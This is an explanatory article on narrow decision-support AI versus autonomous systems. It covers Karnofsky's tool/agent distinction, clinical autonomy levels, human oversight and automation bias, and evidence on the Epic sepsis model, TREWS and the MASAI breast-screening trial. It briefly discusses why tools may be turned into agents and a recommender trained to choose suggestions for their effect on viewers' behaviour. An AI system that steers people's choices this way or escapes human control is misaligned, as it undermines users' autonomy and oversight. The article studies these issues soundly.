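# Narrow decision-support AI and autonomous general systems: control and human judgement

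## What separates a decision-support tool from an autonomous general system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much they leave to the people who use them. A decision-support tool gives a person information or a recommendation and takes no action itself. For example, software can mark a suspicious spot on an X-ray, but the radiologist still decides whether to call the patient back. An autonomous system acts without a person approving each action. Systems also differ in generality, the range of tasks they can do. The X-ray software is narrow because it does one kind of task, while a large language model such as ChatGPT is general because it produces text in reply to almost any request.

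Companies first sold general systems mostly as assistants that answered questions. They now also sell them as agents, which are given a task and then choose and carry out the steps to complete it. Hospitals and research laboratories use all these kinds of software, and the differences affect who makes a decision, how good it is, and whether anyone can step in when the software is wrong.

### Computing an action and carrying it out

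The best-known account of the line between tools and agents comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an essay posted on the web forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. He objected that the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people, assumed such an AI would be an agent.

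He describes each kind of program as a pair of instructions. The first, which tools and agents share, is to calculate from a fixed body of data D which action A would score highest on some measure P. A tool's second instruction is to summarise the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well. An agent's second instruction is to execute A.

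Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The difference between a tool and an agent may be small. Watson, the IBM program that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, ran as an agent on the programme and spoke its answers, but Karnofsky points out that it can just as easily list its top candidates with a score beside each. So a tool need not be any less intelligent than an agent. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the action that follows it, they can choose which kind of system to build.

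In Karnofsky's account, a tool treats its data as fixed, except that it might have a small, safe set of predetermined actions for collecting more, such as Google queries. Where other data would help, it explains why and suggests how to collect them. Karnofsky would let developers drop human review of particular kinds of data collection once experience had shown that they worked as intended, so even his tools could gain some autonomy over time. A tool may also misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he sees no reason to expect deliberate trickery, since neither instruction requires the program to bring anything about.

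Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* dates Karnofsky's essay to May 2013, a year late, and traces the idea to a conversation between Karnofsky and the programmer Jaan Tallinn in May 2011. Writers also define "agent" differently. Anoush Margaryan's *AI is not an agent* (2025) reserves the word for beings that act with forethought and intention and can reflect on what they do. No current machine meets that standard, however many actions it takes. Margaryan is disputing the view that machines have human agency, so her argument does not affect Karnofsky's distinction between displaying and executing.

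### Generality, autonomy, capability and goals

"Narrow" and "autonomous" describe different properties of an AI system, though people often contrast them as if they were opposites. A narrow system can act without anyone watching, while a general one may be limited to answering questions.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) separates three properties: autonomy, or independence of action; generality, or breadth of tasks; and capability, or competence at cognitive tasks, which he calls "intelligence". The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* gives an example of each property without the other two. A bot that bids in auctions has autonomy because it places bids by itself, but it does only that and needs little skill. A small language model has generality because it can produce text on any subject, but it doesn't do so very well and takes no action. AlphaGo,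 Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, has capability because it plays at a superhuman level, but it does nothing else.

Aguirre is concerned about systems that combine all three properties. He thinks systems with two of them are more useful and harder to manage, and he uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system with all three at or above the level of top human experts. He treats autonomy as a spectrum, from passive systems that inform a user to agents that act with less and less human involvement.

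A fourth property, goal-directedness, can accompany any of these. A system is goal-directed if it selects actions for their expected effect on some outcome, whether or not anyone intended that outcome. Aguirre explains that the goal may be one that developers trained the system to reach, such as winning for a Go program. It may also come from a user who gives a chatbot a task, or arise within the system and have only a distant connection with its training.

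Autonomy and goals are separate properties, and a system can have one without the other. An automatic e-mail reply goes out without anyone's approval, but it involves no calculation of consequences. YouTube's video recommender is closer to the opposite case, because it only suggests videos and the viewer chooses what to click. It began by predicting which video a viewer would watch next, but Branwen notes that YouTube later moved it to REINFORCE, a method that learns to favour the choices that bring the most reward. A recommender trained this way picks suggestions for their effect on what viewers do. Google Maps, as Karnofsky describes it, scores routes but does not score ways of displaying them by how likely the driver is to obey. A general system does not need goals either, at least in principle. Scientist AI, for example, is a proposal for a general predictor that has none.

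Generality and autonomy cause different problems. Generality makes a system harder to predict. People know that a top chess program will play chess, even if they can't foresee its every move. Aguirre argues that with a general system, people may not foresee even what kinds of things it will do. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and it turned out to have abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. Autonomy lets errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrects it, it will complete twenty steps without an error only about 54 per cent of the time (0.97^20). A person who checks each step can catch a mistake before the next step builds on it.

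### A five-level scale from medicine

Karnofsky's second instruction is either to display an action or to execute it. Much hospital software does something in between, writing out an order and waiting for a doctor to approve it. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* likewise states that drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order are different levels of agency.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published on 24 November, propose a scale with room for the middle cases. It has five levels, A0 to A4. Software that helps to treat a patient with high blood pressure could sit at any of them:

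| Level | Name | What the software might do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Chart the patient's readings and bring up the relevant guideline |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend a higher dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the new prescription, which goes out only if the doctor approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Change the dose itself, within limits that doctors set in advance |
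| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Run the treatment over months and revise the plan as readings arrive |

One of the two boundaries that matter most is between A1 and A2. Liu and Liu call it the action-enablement boundary because beyond it the software prepares something that a computer can execute. At A1, a doctor who agrees with the advice still has to write the prescription. At A2, the prescription is ready and needs only the doctor's approval, which Liu and Liu require to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The "AI Resident" that Zhai (2026) proposes in *From digital servitude to AI residents* would work roughly at this level, preparing packages of low-risk, routine work for a clinician to review, with links to the sources of its information.

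The line between A2 and A3 is the delegation boundary. Past it, the software acts without anyone approving the particular case at the time, though doctors may well have approved the rules beforehand. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) gives everyday examples: a system places a message in a patient's portal, submits a request to an insurer for prior authorisation, or updates a list of medicines, while a person supervises in name but does not approve each step.

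*Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises an earlier scale of this sort, by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which has ten levels. At level 5, the machine carries out its preferred action if the user approves. At level 6, the user has a set time in which to veto it, and at level 10 the machine acts without informing anyone. The single step from level 5 to level 6 seems to cross Liu and Liu's delegation boundary, since at level 6 a doctor who is busy elsewhere and doesn't veto the action has in effect approved it.

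Liu and Liu classify a task together with an action, in the workflow where a hospital uses it, rather than a product. One product might advise on diagnoses at A1 and send appointment reminders at A3, and the same dosing calculation could be at A1 in one hospital and A3 in another. The level depends on who has authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. They record separately how strongly the output influences the decision, how far into the future the action reaches and how far the system can change its own scope. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with robots in clinical care, gives a reason for such separate entries: a single autonomy label can hide important differences in what the machine does and what people still control.

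The scale measures only autonomy, not how general a system is or how well it works. An A3 system may be as narrow as the auction bot, and a very general language model may stay at A0. Liu and Liu say that their worked examples do not establish reliability or safety, and that independent evaluators have not yet tested whether different people would assign the same levels.

In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, Liu and Liu adapt an idea called the automation scope of practice to decide whether a hospital should delegate a task at all. The hospital divides its work into small tasks and sorts them by clinical risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much they depend on a doctor's knowledge of the context. It delegates drafting and summarising fairly freely, while physicians keep high-stakes judgements that are hard to check or could cause irreversible harm.

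### Controllability, human oversight and automation bias

Controllability is the degree to which people can predict, limit, correct and stop what a system does. Low autonomy usually helps, but an A3 system with tight limits and a reliable off switch may be more controllable than an A1 system whose errors nobody notices.

Aguirre's *Engineering the future* sets a demanding standard for limits. Any autonomy a system has should come with a guarantee in the engineer's sense, meaning a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The most useful breakdown of correcting and stopping is in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), which concerns machines that touch patients, such as a device that repositions someone in bed. Liu and Liu ask whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or treat its effects, and count on the harm staying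 within bounds. They call this combination recoverability and argue that it should restrict what a machine may do, however competent the machine has proved. The test also applies fairly well to software that touches nobody. For example, a hospital can cancel a wrongly booked appointment, but once a patient has read a mistaken diagnosis, the hospital cannot reverse that.

Human oversight means that a person monitors a system and has the knowledge, time and power to change or stop what it does. All of these conditions are necessary, so a nurse who sees an error but lacks the authority to halt the system is not overseeing it. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, classes oversight as a safeguard for deployment rather than a capability of the agent, so a hospital has to supply it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends placing human review before high-consequence or irreversible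 actions, since a review added at the end may be nominal. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not clearly define how much oversight each degree of autonomy needs.

An overseer overrides a system by rejecting or changing what it recommended or did. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, makes overrides rarer than they should be. It takes two forms. A doctor may act on bad advice, or may overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm. When the clinician sees the output may affect this bias. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes two common arrangements. In one, the clinician reviews the case before seeing the AI's output. In the other, the clinician has the output from the start and may never form a view without it.

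Automation bias also makes the levels on the scale harder to tell apart. A doctor who approves every prepared prescription without reading it has turned an A2 system into something close to A3, though the hospital's paperwork still lists a person as deciding each case.

### What defenders of tools and defenders of autonomy claim

Defenders of tool AI argue that people can get most of what they want from AI while still making the decisions themselves. Karnofsky expected even a highly intelligent tool to be extremely useful and far safer than an agent. Aguirre supports continuing to build powerful systems, both narrow and general, as long as none combines high autonomy, generality and capability.

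Defenders of autonomy argue that requiring human approval for every action loses much of the benefit. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) that most commercial clinical products are still assistive or semi-autonomous, and says that realising the full value of AI requires supervised and then full autonomy. Branwen predicts, more than recommends, that people will turn their tools into agents. He argues that agents will be better than tools at thinking as well as acting, because they can choose which data to gather and what to compute.

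## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Each year at least 350,000 American adults with sepsis die in hospital, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Antibiotics and fluids help most when given early, but early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat also occur in many other illnesses. Many hospitals therefore run software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff.

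The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. It is a narrow system whose only output is a risk score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes from data already in the record, such as the patient's age, laboratory results and medicines. A score that reaches the hospital's chosen threshold triggers an alert.

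Staff decide how to respond to a sepsis alert. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied two emergency departments in Houston, Texas, where the alert was a pop-up that interrupted doctors and nurses, but only when they opened the patient's chart. They could then examine the patient, order tests or antibiotics, or carry on with what they were doing. On Liu and Liu's scale this is advisory decision support (A1), because the software orders nothing itself.

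### The 2021 Michigan test

Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it adequately. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The software raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Subtraction gives the other figures:

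| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The software flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. Of its 6,971 flags, 843 were correct, a positive predictive value of 12 per cent. Clinicians would therefore have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

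The figure of eight assumes that clinicians respond only to the first alert for each patient. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that if clinicians re-examined a patient every time the score exceeded 6, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis that would begin within four hours.

Most of the 843 correct alerts were also for patients whom doctors were already treating. Only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

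Epic disputed the study, telling reporters that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. But *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) notes that Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, when the model was already missing two-thirds of them. Epic also objected, in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before it uses the software. This objection is stronger, because the model's accuracy does vary between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more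 patients with several illnesses at once.

### Why a rare condition produces false alarms

In the Michigan test, the software raised an alert for 33 per cent of the patients with sepsis and 17 per cent of those without it. A patient with sepsis was about twice as likely to trigger an alert, but patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 14 to one, so there were about seven false alarms for each correct one.

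Positive predictive value equals *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the share of patients without sepsis who set off the alert, and *p* is the base rate, the share of all patients who have sepsis. Michigan's base rate was 6.6 per cent. The same software would have a positive predictive value of 66 per cent if half the patients had sepsis, and 2 per cent if only 1 per cent had it.

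Better software reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them. A predictor that caught 90 per cent of sepsis cases and raised false alarms for only 10 per cent of the other patients would be far better than Epic's first version, but at Michigan's base rate, 61 per cent of its alerts would still be false.

The base rate also depends on what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Sepsis-3, a definition common in clinical research, gave a rate of 2.9 per cent, while one based on hospital quality reporting rules gave 1.2 per cent. Comparisons between studies that use different definitions are therefore rough.

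### How the first version echoed the clinicians

Epic had reported much better results than the Michigan researchers found. Karandeep Singh, one of those researchers, attributes the gap to Epic's training data in the University of Michigan article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's developers had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset of each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. In effect, they had built a model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and it could not learn from cases that clinicians had missed.

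The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the order could raise the patient's score and trigger an alert that gave her no new information.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They evaluated the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

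| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians also began tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model did no better than chance. Part of the fall in performance arose because a record holds less data early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used data such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell between the second and third tests, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, which suggests that it had relied on clinicians' suspicions as well as on patients' condition.

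In the Houston study, Ostermayer and colleagues found the same weakness in daily use. They examined 145,885 emergency visits in 2023, after the hospitals had switched on the first version. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the median lead time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun. Only 7.6 per cent of alerts preceded sepsis by six hours or less. The alert may have prompted some of the antibiotics and blood cultures that the researchers used to identify sepsis, so the study cannot show how the doctors would have done without the alert.

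### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, which combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. Most published tests are still of the old version. Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, pooled outside studies up to August 2025 and found that the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that those studies had largely tested its first-generation models.

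The largest test of the new version supports Epic on this point. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems that had all tuned the software first. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84.

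For a fair comparison, Wong and colleagues set each hospital system's threshold so that the alert would catch 60 per cent of cases. The positive predictive value was between 13 and 26 per cent, against 7 to 14 per cent for the old version. Catching 60 per cent of cases required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold.

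In the cases it caught, the new version also gave an alert a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the health system. But clinicians could see these alerts, and the researchers counted a case as sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could therefore have prompted the orders that caused a case to be counted as sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

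Dutta and colleagues avoided the difficulty by running the software without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when they discarded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before doctors ordered a lactate test, another common sign that they suspect sepsis. That is still well above the first version's 0.47, though the two studies differ in their patients and definitions.

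The new version of the software gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the software caught about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases instead of 60. Many of them were already so ill on arrival that an alert would have had little time to help.

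False alarms remain the larger problem. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. They recommend silencing further alerts for a patient for a while after the first, and estimate that doing so for eight hours would greatly reduce the number.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a serious drawback to this remedy in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging each prediction separately, as a clinician receives it, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated an eight-hour silence after an alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53.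 They suggest that false alerts soon after admission had silenced later, correct ones.

The 2021 Michigan results are therefore a poor guide to the version Epic now sells, but many hospitals still use the old one. According to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

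### TREWS and the question of whether alerts save lives

Accurate alerts are useful only if they improve patients' outcomes. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and Bayesian Health sells. Like Epic's model, it scans records and alerts clinicians, who evaluate the patient and confirm or reject the warning. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of TREWS's better reputation to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it, but acknowledges that the two systems also differ in their training data, definitions of sepsis and support from hospitals.

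In a study published in 2022, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The researchers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 18.7 per cent lower in relative terms among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, after adjustment for how ill the patients were and how their illness appeared.

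All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones, not hospitals with TREWS and hospitals without it. If well-staffed wards both answered alerts sooner and looked after patients better, the study would find fewer deaths among patients with a prompt response even if the alert made no difference to anyone's treatment. Patients with obvious symptoms may also get a quick confirmation and be easier to treat. The researchers could adjust for differences that appeared in the records, but probably not for how busy a nurse was. The comparison also leaves out the patients TREWS missed and the time staff spent on false alarms, both of which matter to a hospital deciding whether to install it.

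Later accounts often omit this distinction. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the research a trial, though nobody assigned patients or hospitals to go without the system. A Johns Hopkins press release, which the trade magazine 24x7 reported in 2026, credits the system itself with reducing sepsis deaths by 18 per cent. CIDRAP's wording is closer to the evidence because it links the lower mortality to cases in which clinicians acted on the alerts.

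Only a controlled trial could settle the matter, and few have been done for any sepsis alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies, three of which looked beyond accuracy to treatment or outcomes. One was the TREWS study. Another was a single-centre trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients to a different machine-learning alert or to ordinary care. With the alert, 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60 per cent without it. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, at least in that hospital. It doesn't show that TREWS would do the same, or how many lives faster treatment would save.

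The evidence on Epic's model is weaker and mixed. One hospital studied patients who scored 5 or more and had not yet received suitable antibiotics. Their mortality was 24.3 per cent before the hospital began using the score and 15.9 per cent afterwards, but any other changes the hospital made in the meantime could have contributed, and the researchers called for a more rigorous study. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model.

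The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared TREWS on 30 April 2026 under the name Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. TREWS screens patients before anyone suspects sepsis. Other sepsis tools with FDA authorisation require a doctor to suspect it first, Healthcare Dive reports. The clearance means that the agency judged the device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, not that it found the device reduces deaths. The FDA's description of this class of device, reproduced in RegDataLab's *510(k) K250680*, allows clinicians to use the software as an aid, but not as the sole factor in deciding whether a patient has sepsis.

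### Missed cases and ignored alerts

These systems cannot give drugs, so they cannot give a patient the wrong one. A patient can still be harmed if the software misses the case and staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance, which is a form of automation bias. Kamran and colleagues warn that if clinicians had followed Epic's first version, the four-fifths of patients it failed to flag before treatment might not have received timely care. The studies of its accuracy did not measure how often this happened.

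Patients can also be harmed when an alert is right and nobody responds. Staff who receive many false or redundant alerts tend to stop paying attention to them, which is known as alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and blames the workload as well as the software. Their behaviour was understandable, since about seven in eight alerts are false at the positive predictive value found at Michigan, but a doctor who dismissed every alert would also miss the patients with sepsis whom the model had correctly identified.

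A doctor who ignores a correct sepsis alert may lose the patient, whereas the driver in Karnofsky's Google Maps example may lose only a few minutes by ignoring the directions. With a given model, hospitals can reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but they will then miss more cases. A doctor's freedom to reject an alert protects patients only if the doctor has the time and a good enough reason to look at it.

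## AI-supported breast screening

Few sepsis alerts have been tested in a controlled trial, but a very large one has tested software that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. The trial compared radiologists who used a narrow AI tool with radiologists who worked without it.

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, and they recall a woman for further tests if her images look suspicious. Double reading takes up much of scarce specialists' time, mostly on normal images, and still misses cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. According to estimates in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers on the previous mammogram.

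The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial ran at four sites in Sweden's national screening programme. *The Lancet* published its final results in January 2026.

### How the software divides the radiologists' attention

MASAI used Transpara 1.7, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The software scores each woman's examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, on a scale designed to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

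The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they turned them on at the end of the reading. They had instructions to recall women whose examinations were in roughly the highest-scoring 1 per cent, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists made every decision to recall, and two of them discussed difficult cases at a consensus meeting.

On Liu and Liu's scale, the software's scores and marks are advice (A1), but its choice between one reader and two is closer to bounded delegated action (A3), because nobody approved that choice for each individual woman. Only the 7.2 per cent of examinations that scored 10 had a second reading, so more than nine women in ten went without one they would have had under standard care.

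Hernström and colleagues also wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms if they know that cancer is rare among low-scoring images, and miss fewer cancers if they know that it is more common among high-scoring ones.

Software can also direct extra attention to women whose mammograms look normal. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI system identified women at high risk of breast cancer despite a negative mammogram. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times less common among those who then had an MRI scan.

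### More cancers found with fewer readings

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. The same 16 radiologists read images from both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose the group. The researchers left 19 women out of the analysis.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
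| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the software found 29 per cent more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it) and did 44 per cent less reading. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from 9 to 51 per cent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared, was the same in both groups. The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers than the other group.

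### What the non-inferiority result means

Finding more cancers at screening helps women only if those cancers would otherwise have done harm. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which is 12 per cent lower with AI (ratio 0.88).

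ecancer presents this as a proven effect, stating that AI-supported mammography reduces later diagnoses by 12 per cent. The evidence is weaker than that. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall in interval cancers to an 18 per cent rise. The difference amounts to 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women, and chance could easily produce it.

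MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20 per cent. The top of the confidence interval was an 18 per cent rise in interval cancers, so the trial narrowly met its target. A rise of that size would mean roughly one additional interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened. A programme short of radiologists might reasonably accept that risk in return for far fewer readings and more cancers found at screening.

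Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Interval cancers are so rare that a trial would need well over half a million women in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 12 per cent reduction. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but the numbers are small and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

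### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms in a woman's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery or other treatment that does her no good.

Because MASAI assigned women at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer at the start. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction in interval cancers would be about 33. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening appointment.

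Some of the extra cancers may be ones that standard screening would have found a round or two later, so the software detected them earlier. Others may be overdiagnosed. MASAI covered one round of screening, which is too short to distinguish these cases. Later rounds could help, since a lasting gap in total cancers found between the two groups would point to overdiagnosis. But Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun adopting AI-supported screening, which may make a long comparison with standard reading difficult.

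The types of cancer found give some indirect evidence about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers are a common source of overdiagnosis, but Hernström and colleagues found no increase in them. The other 53 were invasive and mostly small. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets this pattern as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The panel may be right, but 33 of the 53 invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

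Overdiagnosis would also inflate the trial's sensitivity figures, because each harmless cancer found at screening counts as a success. Sánchez points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) that none of MASAI's three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### One country and one product

MASAI tested one version of one product, on one make of mammography machine, in one country. All but two of its radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. These are good reasons to doubt that other programmes would get the same results.

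*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found that average detection was almost the same with AI as with standard double reading. Among the studies that used software to sort examinations by risk, MASAI was the only clear outlier. Two large studies, however, found increases similar to MASAI's. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a rise from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens in Denmark, and 6.7 per 1,000 with AI against 5.7 without it in the German study PRAIM. Neither study randomised women, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

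AI performance can also depend on the mammography machine. A study described by the University of St. Gallen compared performance across machines and found that it remained poor on one with an unusual distribution of scores. The study recommends validating the software on each machine before use and warns that adjusting the threshold may not be enough. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its system at 12 screening sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the scores had shifted and the threshold needed recalibration. Hospitals that use Epic's sepsis model have a similar problem.

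### When the suggestions are wrong

MASAI measured how radiologists performed with software that was usually right, while *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of incorrect suggestions. In the 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

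| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

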